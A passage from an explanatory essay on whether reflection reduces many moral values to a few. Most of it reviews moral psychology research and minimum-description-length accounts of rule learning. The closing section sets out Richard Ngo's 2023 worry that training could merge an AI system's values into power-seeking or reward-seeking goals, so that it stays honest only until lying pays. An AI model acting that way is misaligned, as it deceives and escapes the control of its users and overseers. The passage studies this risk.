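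A single dinner is a crude measure, because an ethicist who has halved the meat she eats could still have had some the night before. Even so, with views as far apart as 60% and 19%, one would expect some difference in what people ate. Schwitzgebel points out that any tendency to match conduct to belief should have made ethicists behave slightly better, unless something else offset it.

If the compression view is right, one principle should predict ethicists' choices better than it predicts other people's. None of these studies tested this directly, because none fitted a rule to each person's conduct. But an ethicist may have a short argument against eating meat, that animals suffer and their suffering counts, and still eat according to habit, appetite and what her family is having. Her theory would then be simpler than her motives, which Kulveit suspected is true of many utilitarians.

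Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes how Philipp Schönegger and a colleague repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. On most questions the ethicists again behaved no better than anyone else, but they held stricter views on eating meat and reported eating less of it. Their arguments may have changed their diet, or people who had already given up meat may have been more likely to become ethicists. Following students from before their first ethics course would help to distinguish between these explanations.

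## Whether older and more reflective people have fewer or simpler moral concerns

Few people study ethics, but age and general reflectiveness can be studied in anyone. If reflection reduces many values to a few, older and more reflective people should have fewer moral concerns and reason about them more simply. A person could do one without the other. A judge might care only about fairness but write about it at length and with subtlety, while a child might care about fairness, loyalty and obedience but mention only one at a time.

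### Five kinds of concern

Most research on the range of people's moral concerns uses moral foundations theory. *Intuitive ethics* (Haidt and Joseph, 2004) sets out its basic idea, that people are born prepared to have certain moral intuitions and that cultures build different virtues from them. The theory originally listed five foundations. *Activating analytic thinking enhances the value given to individualizing moral foundations* (Yilmaz and Saribay, 2017) summarises what each one is supposed to have evolved to do. The examples in the last column are invented.

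| Foundation | Supposed function | An act that goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children and the weak | Mocking a disabled classmate |
| Fairness | Catching cheats | Taking credit for a colleague's work |
| Loyalty | Making sacrifices for one's group | Selling a team's tactics to its rivals |
| Authority | Keeping order in a hierarchy | Swearing at a grandparent |
| Sanctity | Staying physically and spiritually clean | Having sex in a church |

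Psychologists call care and fairness the "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" because they hold groups together. On half of the usual questionnaire's 30 items, people rate how relevant something is to judging an act, such as whether the person betrayed their group. On the other half, they rate how far they agree with moral statements, such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing. Political liberals mostly value care and fairness, while conservatives value all five about equally.

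Psychologists disagree about whether mental effort narrows or widens people's moral concerns. Haidt and a colleague argue that everyone has all five foundations and that liberals have suppressed the binding ones since the Enlightenment. John Jost and others argue that everyone starts with care and fairness, and that conservatives add the rest because they dislike change and equality.

Researchers have tried to settle this by distracting people while they answer the questionnaire. In one experiment Yilmaz and Saribay describe, distracted conservatives put less value on the binding foundations, as Jost would predict, but two attempts to repeat the result failed. In another, distracted people valued both care and authority more. Yilmaz and Saribay suspect that the questionnaire's design partly explains these results, because agreeing with any item raises the score and distracted people tend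 to agree with whatever they read.

Evidence from outside the laboratory gives Haidt's side some support. Researchers surveyed representative samples of people six weeks before the 2005 London bombings and a month after. Loyalty was stronger after the bombings and fairness weaker, especially among liberals. The survey predated the standard questionnaire and measured the foundations less reliably, but it suggests that people can still hold a value that seems almost absent until they feel threatened.

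### Harmless acts in three cities

Greene's figures on broken promises to a dead mother came from *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), for which Haidt, Koller and Dias interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and the poorer Recife. Half were 10 to 12 years old and half were 19 to 26. Half of each age group came from poorer communities, and the other half were private-school pupils or university students.

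The other stories, including the one about the family that eats its dead dog, were meant to be just as harmless but more offensive. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag to clean the bathroom. In another, a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before he cooks it. The interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing it would bother the listener, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. They also asked people to imagine one country where the act is common and another where it never happens, and to say whether either custom was wrong.

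Children called the custom wrong in 69% of cases and adults in 39%. The story about the dog shows how much this depended on background:

| | Children who called the custom wrong | Adults who called the custom wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower status | 97% | 60% |
| Recife, higher status | 80% | 13% |
| Porto Alegre, lower status | 80% | 60% |
| Porto Alegre, higher status | 53% | 17% |
| Philadelphia, lower status | 80% | 57% |
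| Philadelphia, higher status | 27% | 7% |

As with the broken promise, adults were more permissive than children in every group. But poor adults in Philadelphia answered much like poor adults in Recife, and very differently from students at the university nearby. The students in the three cities also resembled each other far more than the private-school children did. Going to university, or being the sort of person who goes, seems to matter more than being ten years older.

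The interviews also included an ordinary harmful act, in which a girl pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him. Again, fewer adults than children (72% against 89%) were willing to call the act wrong when it was another country's custom. Among Recife's better-off groups, the figure was 93% for children and 50% for adults. Yet 89% of adults wanted someone to stop or punish the girl, so they still cared about harm. Part of the difference between children and adults must therefore come from a growing reluctance to criticise foreigners. If anything, the interviews understated the gap, because the interviewers had first taught the children that some differences between countries are fine.

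The Philadelphia students said that 65% of the offensive acts would bother them, a higher figure than for the students in either Brazilian city, but they wanted someone to stop or punish only 19%. This is what we would expect if reflection leads people to overrule an intuition without weakening it. However, nobody had interviewed these students as children to find out whether they once more often treated such reactions as reasons to interfere.

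Haidt and colleagues also checked what best predicted each person's judgments. In the most permissive groups, people's judgments of a custom matched whether they saw a victim 66% of the time and whether the act bothered them 55% of the time. In the groups that condemned the most, the figures were 56% and 70%. The permissive groups relied more on harm, but 66% is not much better than chance, so harm can't have been all they considered.

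### What a puzzle about a ball can measure

Most studies of reflective people use the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short puzzles. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people's first thought is 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20. The test is supposed to measure whether people check a tempting answer before giving it.

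Yilmaz and Saribay cite research by Gordon Pennycook and others which found that people who think more analytically were less likely to condemn disgusting acts and put less value on the binding foundations. Taken at face value, this means that people who reflect more have a narrower range of moral concerns. Reynolds et al. (2020), in *Bound Together for God and Country*, link this pattern to religion and politics, because unreflective people are on average more religious and more conservative. They accept that the influence could run the other way, with people taking their moral values from their church or party. In that case, a reflective person might care less about authority only because she left the church.

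People can also fail the test's bat-and-ball puzzle because they are careless or bad at arithmetic. Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015), in *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, found that puzzles with no tempting wrong answer predicted moral judgments just as well. The habit of resisting a first thought may therefore not be what links the test to morality. Scores also had no relation to any of the five foundations among the Turkish adults whom Yilmaz and Saribay tested without prompting them to reflect.

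### Permitting more and requiring less

If reflection led people to a single principle of welfare, good scorers on the test should be utilitarians. Some studies had suggested that they are. Royzman, Landy and Leeman (2015), in *Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?*, thought that the design of earlier experiments had confused two different views. Someone who accepts pushing the stranger off the footbridge may think it a duty, or may think it a choice that nobody can be blamed for making either way. To tell these people apart, a researcher has to ask about both options:

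| View | Is it permissible to push him? | Is it permissible not to? |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly utilitarian | Yes | No |
| Strictly deontological | No | Yes |
| Minimalist | Yes | Yes |

In two studies, people who did well on the test tended to be minimalists. They were no more likely than others to show a strictly utilitarian or strictly deontological pattern of answers, and no more willing to personally sacrifice someone. The result held after Royzman and colleagues controlled for age, sex, education and mood.

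"Moral minimalism" reduces the number of things people must do, but it doesn't show which values they hold. Two minimalists may agree that it is permissible either to kill one person to save five or to let the five die, but for different reasons. One may have two strong values in conflict, thinking that saving five people and not killing one are both so important that neither settles the matter. The other may think that morality doesn't apply in such an emergency, and may have no values that bear on the case.

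Royzman and colleagues also found that people with more empathy were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. So people who choose to save the most lives may sometimes do so because the victim's fate troubles them less, which would make their motive simpler but hardly more mature.

The usual dilemmas have another defect, since every vote for saving the larger number counts as a vote against the rule on harming. Byrd and Conway (2019), in *Not All Who Ponder Count Costs*, used a method called process dissociation, which estimates the two tendencies separately. It compares dilemmas in which harming someone prevents something worse with dilemmas in which the harm achieves too little to be worth it. People who care about results should refuse only the second kind of harm. People who follow a rule against harming should refuse both. The standard calculation is:

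*U* = (refusals when the harm achieves little) − (refusals when it prevents something worse)

*D* = (refusals when it prevents something worse) ÷ (1 − *U*)

*U* measures sensitivity to results and *D* measures sensitivity to the rule. In a hypothetical example, Ana refuses 95% of the harms that achieve little and 35% of those that prevent something worse, while Ben refuses 60% and 35%. They would look identical in an ordinary experiment, where the harm always prevents something worse. But Ana's scores are *U* = 0.60 and *D* = 0.88, and Ben's are *U* = 0.25 and *D* = 0.47, so Ana is more sensitive to both results and the rule.

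Byrd and Conway found that people who did well on arithmetic puzzles like the one about the ball scored higher only on *U*, while people who did well on logic problems scored higher on both *U* and *D*. The first result fits the idea that reflective people care more about results, although counting lives is itself arithmetic. The second suggests that careful thinkers respond to more than one consideration. But they may just read the dilemmas properly. Someone who answered at random would refuse half the time in each kind of dilemma and get *U* = 0 and *D* = 0.5, so paying attention could raise both scores.

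### Making people reflect

These findings about reflective people are all correlations. Students and good puzzle-solvers differ from other people in income, politics, religion and friends, and any of these could explain why they condemn less. A stronger test is to make some people, chosen at random, reflect more and see whether their answers change.

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, prompted people to reflect by giving them the Cognitive Reflection Test before a set of moral dilemmas. The participants gave more utilitarian answers as a result. Royzman and colleagues' work raises the possibility that reflection made some of them more permissive rather than more utilitarian.

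Yilmaz and Saribay studied the range of people's moral concerns. In their first experiment, 396 Turkish adults answered the moral foundations questionnaire before or after the three puzzles. In the second, 103 students solved similar puzzles, and half also had ten minutes of training in avoiding the tempting answers. The table shows average scores on a six-point scale.

| Group | Care and fairness | Loyalty, authority and sanctity |
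|---|---|---|
| Adults, puzzles first | 3.94 | 3.31 |
| Adults, puzzles last | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Students, trained | 4.78 | 3.19 |
| Students, untrained | 4.46 | 3.13 |

Yilmaz and Saribay found that reflection raised people's scores for care and fairness, whatever their politics, and left their scores for the binding concerns (loyalty, authority and sanctity) unchanged. They had expected the binding scores to fall. This is the best evidence available on whether reflection narrows morality, and it counts against narrowing, at least in the short run. The gap between the two kinds of concern did grow, so these people might choose fairness over loyalty more often when the two conflict, but they would still hold both values and only weigh them differently.

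One reason for caution is that the untrained students had also just done the puzzles, which were meant to produce reflection in the first experiment. Yilmaz and Saribay had earlier tried two standard ways of prompting analytic thought, and neither worked, but the puzzles seemed to. In a separate check, people who had done them solved an average of 1.41 out of three trick questions about probability, compared with 0.90 for those who hadn't. Yilmaz and Saribay also discuss an experiment by other researchers in which thinking abstractly raised care and fairness and lowered the binding foundations. It compared abstract thinking only with concrete thinking, so either could have caused the difference.

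Ten minutes of puzzles is a poor substitute for years spent thinking about how to live. To show that reflection reduces the number of values people hold, researchers would have to randomly assign people to reflect on their own moral views over months, and question them before and long afterwards. If some concerns declined, the researchers would also need to show that those concerns no longer affected what people do when nobody asks for a justification, and that they did not return under threat, as loyalty seems to have done in London. Finally, they would have to check whether people still wanted the remaining values for their own sake, because someone could stop endorsing three values on a questionnaire and remain attached to a dozen that it doesn't cover.

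### Lower scores on everything

Researchers cannot assign age at random, so they have to rely on comparisons. In *The Development of a Moral Compass*, Gouwy, Bostyn and colleagues (2025) gave 30 short descriptions of wrongdoing to 778 Belgians aged 10 to 17. Older participants scored lower on every moral foundation. For fairness, authority and sanctity, the rate of decline varied with age. Girls put more emphasis than boys on care and liberty.

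If adolescents were reducing their values to a few, some scores should fall while others held steady. A fall in all of them, including care, is harder to interpret. A 16-year-old might give a classmate's insult a lower score because she cares less about insults, because she has learned about torture and war and wants to keep the top of the scale for those, or because she sees more excuses. In Jambon and Smetana's interviews, older children were more lenient than younger ones towards a child who hurt someone to prevent a fall, but not towards one who did so for selfish reasons.

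Suppose a boy of 11 rates three acts 5, 4 and 3, and at 16 rates them 4, 3 and 2. The order of the acts and the distances between them are the same, so if he had to choose which to prevent, he would choose as before. He would act differently only if morality as a whole had come to matter less to him relative to something else, such as his own convenience. That could well happen in adolescence, since 14-year-olds were the most willing to let someone keep the banknote, but it would mean that he cared less about the same things. To find out whether it happens, researchers would have to offer adolescents something they want and see how much of it they give up to avoid each kind of wrong.

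### Autonomy, community and divinity

Ratings also depend on the researcher choosing the concerns in advance. The psychologist Lene Jensen asks people for their own reasons and sorts them into three "ethics", an idea she developed from the work of Richard Shweder:

- **Autonomy** covers the welfare, interests and rights of individuals, including oneself.
- **Community** covers duties to others and the good of groups such as a family or a nation.
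- **Divinity** covers God's authority, natural law and spiritual purity.

Lene Jensen expects moral reasons based on autonomy to appear early and stay fairly common, and reasons based on community to grow in number and variety. She expects reasons based on divinity to be rare in childhood and to become more common in adolescence where the culture encourages them. She treats these patterns as templates that each culture alters.

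Jensen and McKenzie, in *The Moral Reasoning of U.S. Evangelical and Mainline Protestant Children*, tested this on 120 American Presbyterians. Half belonged to an evangelical church and half to a more liberal "mainline" one. The children were 7 to 12, the adolescents 13 to 18 and the adults 36 to 57. Interviewers asked them about five public issues, including divorce, capital punishment and giving money to beggars, and one moral experience of their own. The table shows the average number of reasons people gave for each public issue.

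| | Autonomy | Community | Divinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical children | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Evangelical adolescents | 1.02 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Evangelical adults | 0.68 | 1.50 | 1.19 |
| Mainline children | 1.49 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Mainline adolescents | 1.49 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Mainline adults | 1.21 | 0.88 | 0.20 |

The two groups of children reasoned in much the same way, mostly about individuals. By middle age, the evangelicals gave fewer reasons about individuals and many more about community and God, while the mainline adults relied on reasons about individuals and community. Neither pattern is a general narrowing of moral concerns. The mix of reasons depended on the church as well as on age, so studying only one of these congregations would have led to a different conclusion about the effect of age.

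The total number of reasons people gave also rose with age, from an average of 12.6 among children to 16.5 among adolescents and 16.8 among adults. The variety of community reasons also rose between childhood and adolescence. Evangelical adults gave more reasons than evangelical adolescents (19.5 against 17.6), while mainline adults gave fewer than mainline adolescents (14.1 against 15.4). Some concerns peaked in the teens, with adolescents talking more about rights and fairness than adults did.

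The mainline adults show how a survey can miss a value. They seldom mentioned God when judging other people's behaviour, but did so about twice as often when explaining their own. From a questionnaire on public issues, religion would seem hardly to matter to their morality. They may have thought religion was no basis for telling strangers what to do, much as the Philadelphia students thought about their disgust.

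These results seem to conflict with those of Haidt and colleagues, in whose study adults cited autonomy more often than children did (31% of explanations against 20%). Age may explain some of the difference. Nobody in that study was over 26, and Jensen and McKenzie expect autonomy reasoning to rise temporarily among people in their twenties in cultures that give them years to work out who they are. If they are right, a study that stops at university graduation tests people when they are most individualistic. The offensive stories may also have prompted different reasons than the questions about divorce did. Both studies compared different people at one time, and the Presbyterian adults had grown up decades before the children. Only a study that follows young adults into their forties could show whether the other concerns return.

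### Simple and complex reasoning

A count of reasons doesn't show whether someone can relate them to each other. Integrative complexity does, since it scores both differentiation and integration from 1 to 7. These invented answers to the question about beggars show how the scale works, with even numbers marking the steps in between:

| Score | Answer | Why it gets this score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Give. They're hungry and you aren't." | One consideration |
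| 3 | "They may be hungry, but some of them will spend it on drink." | Two considerations, with no link between them |
| 5 | "The likelier it is that money will feed an addiction, the less kind it is to hand it over, so I buy them a sandwich." | The two considerations affect each other |
| 7 | "What I owe a beggar depends on what the city provides. If the shelters are full, my sandwich matters and walking past is hard to defend. If they're good, I do more by paying for them through my taxes, though someone they turn away still has a claim on me." | A general idea explains when each consideration matters |

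The person who gave the last answer may want only what the first person wanted, which is for hungry people to eat. A score can therefore rise from 1 to 7 without any new terminal value.

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed the value pluralism model to explain when people bother with such reasoning. Trade-offs are tiring to think about and unpleasant to admit, so people avoid them if they can. When one value clearly matters more to them, they favor it and say little about the other. They reason in complex ways when two values conflict and they hold both strongly and about equally. Tetlock tested this by having people rank their values and then write about policies that forced a choice between values, such as allowing the security services to open private mail. Those who gave liberty and security similar, high rankings tended to write the most complex answers.

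Put in numbers, someone who gives liberty 9 and security 8 should struggle with the question about mail. Someone who gives them 9 and 2 should find it easy, and so should someone who gives them 2 and 1 and doesn't much care. On this model, a simple answer can come from a person with few values, from one who has ranked many, or from one who is indifferent. Nor does complexity have to increase with maturity. A woman who spends her thirties torn between her career and her parents' care may decide at fifty that her parents come first. She would then talk about it more simply while wanting both things as much as most people do. (Tetlock's evidence is correlational, so a habit of complex thinking might also lead people to rank values equally.)

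This may be one reason why the research on age that Suedfeld and colleagues reviewed in 1992 pointed in both directions. Another is illness. Suedfeld and a colleague had earlier scored the letters of eminent people and found that complexity fell in the period before death. Such a decline probably comes from failing health rather than from wisdom or a last step towards a single principle.

Older people may give simpler answers to moral questions because they have settled their priorities or because of cognitive decline, and asking about an unfamiliar conflict should help distinguish the two. A healthy old man who long ago decided how to weigh honesty against kindness should speak simply about that, but at greater length about a conflict he has never faced, such as whether to tell his granddaughter what a genetic test has revealed about her father. If he were in cognitive decline, his answers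 to both questions should become simpler.

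## When one principle serves a learner better than many rules

With experience, some people unify their moral views under one principle, while others add distinctions. The same way of learning could produce both changes. A learner who always prefers the shortest accurate account of the cases she has met will sometimes replace many rules with one principle, and sometimes do the reverse.

### Counting the bits

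Computer scientists call this preference the minimum description length principle. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates it with a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. Replacing the times with Newton's law and a list of how far each time differs from the law's prediction makes the description shorter, because any regularity in data can be used to compress it.

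Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, apply the idea to yes-or-no classifications, such as whether the weather on a given Saturday morning suits some activity. Two people have the same list of cases, but only one knows the answers and has to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. She could send one bit per case. If the answers follow a pattern, she can save bits by sending a rule and then pointing out the cases it gets wrong:

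description length = bits for the rules + bits for naming the cases they get wrong

If the rule gets *k* of *n* cases wrong, the number of bits needed to identify the errors is log₂ of the number of ways to choose *k* cases from *n*. For example, there are 4,950 ways to choose 2 cases from 100, so identifying 2 errors takes about 12 bits.

Suppose a woman firmly believes that some of a set of 100 lies are wrong and the rest are acceptable. A rulebook covering white lies, surprise parties, testimony in court and so on takes 160 bits to write down and matches all her opinions. The single principle that a lie is wrong if it hurts someone takes 30 bits but fails to match her opinion on two of the lies.

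| Cases | Principle's error rate | Principle plus its errors | Rulebook | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 30 + 12 = 42 | 160 | Principle |
| 1,000 | 2% | 30 + 138 = 168 | 160 | Rulebook |
| 1,000 | 1% | 30 + 78 = 108 | 160 | Principle |
| 2,000 | 1% | 30 + 158 = 188 | 160 | Rulebook |

The rulebook takes the same number of bits however many cases it covers, while the number of bits needed to identify the principle's errors keeps growing. The rulebook becomes the shorter description after about 950 cases if the principle's error rate is 2%, and after about 1,650 if it is 1%. With only 100 cases, a plain list of her opinions would take 100 bits, so she would not yet have any reason to believe in a 160-bit rulebook.

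She can also combine the principle with a rule. Suppose that 15 of the 20 errors in 1,000 cases are harmless lies told in court, which she thinks wrong anyway, and that a rule against lying in court takes 25 bits. The principle and this one exception take 55 bits, and naming the 5 remaining errors takes about 43. The total of 98 bits is much shorter than either the full rulebook or the principle with all 20 errors named. With 100 cases, the exception would not have been worth adding, because naming both errors took only 12 bits, fewer than the 25 for the exception.

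### When more experience should add detail

The rulebook becomes the better choice only because it fits the 900 new cases as well as the first 100. If the woman's exceptions depended on her mood, or on which of two trolley cases she had read first, no fixed set of rules would predict the next ones. Quinlan and Rivest note that a system which fits every known case often does worse on new cases than a smaller one that gets some of the known cases wrong. Experience should therefore favour detail where a simple principle misses real structure, and favour simplicity where it does not. (Researchers still debate whether such reasoning holds for large neural networks, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out.)

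On this account, age matters less than how many varied cases a person has faced and how often their principle has failed. A magistrate who has heard a thousand witnesses has more reason to add exceptions to a principle against lying than someone of the same age who has led a quiet life.

The total also depends on the learner's concepts, because the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another, as Grünwald warns. A child with no general concept of harm might need 150 bits to spell out the principle. Including its two errors would bring the total to 162 bits, slightly more than the rulebook's.

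None of these totals counts terminal values, since a long rulebook can serve a single end and a short rule can rank several.

### What makes a moral verdict an error

The woman can't check her principle's verdict on lying in court the way she could check a prediction about a falling object with a clock. An "error" in this example is only a verdict that conflicts with one she already accepts, so the calculation assumes that the judgments conservatism protects are correct. She could also remove an error by changing her mind about the case. If she gave up all 20 of her conflicting verdicts, the 30-bit principle would describe her opinions perfectly.

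How much she should resist doing so depends on how she weighs brevity against fit. Quinlan and Rivest allow the two to have different weights. If the woman gave errors half as much weight, she would keep the principle at 1,000 cases, by 99 bits to 160. The best "rule" is to give every case the same verdict if brevity has enough weight, and to keep every exception if errors do. The arithmetic doesn't determine which weights she should use. It also treats all errors alike, so approving of a murder counts no more than condemning a white lie.

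Consequences can provide a standard that depends less on a person's earlier judgments. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave people 13 realistic dilemmas. In each, a moral rule favoured one option and a comparison of costs and benefits favoured the other. People saw how each choice turned out before they made the next.

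In the first experiment, the researchers made one approach always turn out well. The share of people who decided by weighing costs and benefits rose from 51.8% on the first dilemma to 68.2% on the last when that approach succeeded, and fell from 55.7% to 44.3% when following rules succeeded. In later experiments, what people had learned carried over to donations of real money. The same kind of learning can therefore move people towards a general method or towards particular rules, depending on their experience. But outside experiments one approach seldom succeeds every time, and participants still had to judge which outcomes were good.

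### Learning how far a rule reaches

Children also have to work out what each rule covers. Parents mostly tell them "no" or "don't", and seldom explain whether a rule applies to everyone, or whether it forbids letting something happen as well as causing it. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks children infer this from the examples they encounter.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that such learners would interpret rules more narrowly than a utilitarian does. In their experiments, described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), people saw examples in which someone broke an unfamiliar rule by doing something that caused a certain result. They concluded that other acts with that kind of result also broke the rule, but that failing to prevent the result did not. They extended the rule to such failures only if the examples had included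 some. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that people needed only one example of a harmful act to infer that a rule was about acts.

Nichols explains this by the "size principle". When several hypotheses fit the evidence, the one that allows the fewest possibilities gains the most from each new example. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, illustrates it with dice. A friend picks a die at random from a set of dice with 6 to 10 sides and rolls it 12 times, always getting a number below 6. A six-sided die lands below 6 on five rolls in six, and a ten-sided die on only half. Each roll therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by 5/3, and after 12 rolls they are about 460 to 1. In the same way, if a rule forbade both causing and allowing some harm, it would be a strange coincidence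 if every example a child met involved causing it.

In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested whether people are sensitive to size in this way. They showed 480 adults and 120 children an island with about 100 inhabitants, some called Hibbles and the rest Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. Participants then saw a video in which four ribbon-wearers from one group were each described as breaking a rule. They had to judge whether the rule forbade ribbons for that group or for everyone.

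If an example is equally likely to be anyone the rule covers, the size principle gives:

probability of *n* examples = (1 ÷ share of islanders the rule covers)ⁿ, up to a constant

Four examples favour the narrow rule by (1 ÷ 0.2)⁴, or 625 to 1, when the group makes up 20% of the island, but by only about 2.4 to 1 when it makes up 80%. The table shows how often people applied the rule to everyone they were asked about, including a purple, spiky visitor to the island.

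| | Examples from a 20% group | Examples from an 80% group |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 5–6 | 62% | 58% |
| Ages 7–8 | 24% | 55% |
| Adults | 24% | 44% |

The youngest children usually inferred a broad rule whatever the evidence, while older children and adults narrowed it when the evidence warranted it. This is a clear case of learners adding a distinction with age. However, the rules were arbitrary ones about clothes, and the younger children's answers did vary somewhat with the evidence when they put the rule into their own words.

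People of all ages also generalised more than the size principle alone justifies. When the examples came from the 20% group, a learner with no initial preference between the two rules should have extended the rule to the other group about 0.1% of the time, but adults did so 28% of the time. Partington and colleagues point out that learners need some preference for broad rules, because without one the best hypothesis would always be that a rule covers only the examples already seen.

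Description length favors broad rules because they are shorter to state. Suppose that adding "for Glerks" to "no ribbons" takes 8 bits. On the island where Glerks are the minority, 7 Glerks and 28 Hibbles wear ribbons. Picking out one ribbon-wearer takes 2.8 bits from the 7 Glerks and 5.1 bits from all 35. The narrow rule therefore saves 2.3 bits per example, so four examples are enough to make up for its extra words. If Glerks were the 80% majority, the narrow rule would save only 0.3 bits per example and would need 25 examples.

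### Why reflection can broaden what examples narrowed

The rules people have already learned also affect what they expect of new ones. In Ayars and Nichols's first study, some people learned three rules against allowing certain outcomes, while others learned three rules against producing them. The first group was more likely to think the next rule also forbade allowing something. So people may assume morality is mainly about acts because most of the rules they learned as children were about acts.

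If this is right, the distinction between doing and allowing comes from sensible inference, whereas Greene attributes many such judgments to alarm-like emotions. But a learner can correctly infer what a rule covers even if the rule is a bad one. May objects that learners rely mostly on what parents or society call a violation, which can be a poor guide to ethics. He also doubts that statistical learning explains why many Americans came to accept gay people. Often they already loved a child or friend who came out, and had to make their moral views consistent with that love.

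*Learning social rules* describes another way to go beyond the examples, which is to ask what a rule is for. Someone who learned that men may vote would infer from the examples that the right belongs to men. If she asked why anyone should have a vote, she would struggle to find a purpose that applied only to men. Asking about purposes can thus remove a distinction learned from examples. This is close to what Sidgwick hoped reflection would do, although a rule's purpose need not be welfare.

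People can easily lose the purpose of a rule when they pass it on. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025), people read, for instance, that purple berries were poisonous to Glerks, and wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child. Other people read those messages and wrote their own, and so on for four generations. More and more messages said only "don't eat the purple berries". On a six-point scale, agreement that eating them was forbidden rose from 3.48 among people who read the original text to 4.32 in the last generation.

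These messages became shorter, but nobody had found a more general principle. A child who knows only the prohibition can't tell whether it still applies to berries that someone has made safe to eat. A society that teaches this way could accumulate many short rules and forget the few purposes behind them.

People can also use a short list of rules to judge cases it doesn't mention. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told adults about a farm with four barns and only two rules. When the rules allowed mice into the red and yellow barns, people thought the green barn was off limits, but when the rules kept mice out of those two, people thought the green one was fine. Among children aged 4 to 6 who were given prohibitions, the older ones were more likely to make the same inference as adults. Such a default takes few bits to encode and saves a learner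 from needing a rule for everything.

### Went, goed, went

Children learning English often say "went" correctly at first, then start to say "goed", and later return to "went". They seem to begin by memorising single words. Once they know enough verbs, they notice that most past tenses end in "-ed" and apply the rule too widely. Eventually they use the rule and remember its exceptions.

Description length explains why a rule appears when it does. If memorising each past tense takes 10 bits and the "-ed" rule takes 50, a child who knows four verbs does better to memorise them. With 100 verbs, ten of them irregular, the rule and its exceptions take 150 bits, compared with 1,000 for memorising everything. But the shortest description still includes "went", so "goed" must have another cause, such as a memory of "went" that is too weak to stop the child from using the rule.

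*Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* (Endress and Ahmed, 2022) compares learning of this kind with learning what a society accepts. Many researchers think that a grammatical rule has to occur with many different words before people learn it, while an exception has to occur often. Similarly, Endress and Ahmed found that people rated a behaviour as more acceptable after reading that ten individuals had each done it once than after reading that one individual had done it ten times.

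The adolescent dip looks much like the curve for "went". In Nucci and Turiel's interviews, 14-year-olds were the most willing to let someone keep the dropped $10. They may have been applying a useful new idea, that some things are a person's own business, to cases it doesn't fit. This would explain why they went wrong over money that "nobody took" but still condemned unprovoked hitting. Children often see people get into trouble for hitting and seldom find a stranger's money, so their judgment about hitting should be harder to change, like a common irregular verb. The comparison is also consistent with the different results in China, because young people who grow up with different examples should misapply the idea to different acts.

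But a child says "goed" by applying one rule and ignoring an exception, whereas the 14-year-olds were considering more features of the situation than the 8-year-olds and couldn't yet relate them. The recoveries also differ, because a child who goes back to "went" has relearned an exception justified only by custom, while the 16-year-olds could explain why keeping the money was still a kind of stealing.

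A child also gains nothing by saying "goed", while a teenager who believes in a right to keep found money could gain $10. Self-interest can't explain the whole dip, but it may have made the new idea more attractive. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking 14-year-olds about cases in which the idea of personal choice works against them, such as a stranger finding $10 that the 14-year-old lost. If they have overextended the idea, they should say that the stranger may keep the money.

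## Whether AI systems simplify their values

Ngo wrote about human values mainly to predict how the values of AI systems might change. When he published *Value systematization* in 2023, assistants such as ChatGPT already had to balance obedience, brevity and kindness, which could conflict. He expected more capable systems to start with many such values and worried that training would merge them into a few broader ones that nobody had chosen.

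### Ngo's argument of 2023

Training adjusts a neural network's connections step by step to fit a set of examples. Many settings of the connections would fit the same examples, and training tends to find simple ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Developers often strengthen it, for instance with "weight decay", which steadily weakens connections the network doesn't need.

In 2023, Ngo described value systematization as "grokking values". In grokking, a network that has stopped improving on its training examples gets much better at new ones if training continues. A network learning arithmetic, for example, might first memorise the sums it has seen and only much later find a method that works for all sums. The usual explanation is that the method is simpler than a long list of memorised answers, and training eventually favours the simpler solution. Grokking was the closest thing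 Ngo could find in AI at the time to the way a scientific theory absorbs earlier ideas.

He expected training to give an AI system a mixture of values. Trainers would reward honesty and obedience on purpose. They would reward curiosity, or emotional bonds with users, in some settings but not others. They would also reward some things by mistake, such as merely appearing trustworthy. The table shows how he thought some of these values might merge.

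| Values that training rewards | Broader value that might replace them |
|---|---|
| Emotional bonds with users; appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Curiosity; access to more tools; stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Obedience; appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |
| Human morality; cooperating with other AIs | Benevolence towards others |
| Obedience; human morality | Doing what people would want under ideal conditions |

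Ngo counts the last two as helpful. The others worry him because separate values constrain each other. Seizing power would violate honesty, obedience and several other values, so a system that still had them all would probably behave acceptably. A system with one broad value might stay honest only because honesty was useful, and its everyday behaviour might not change until it could gain more by lying. The values might not merge until the system met an unfamiliar situation. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning it.

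### Why AI systems might simplify less than people

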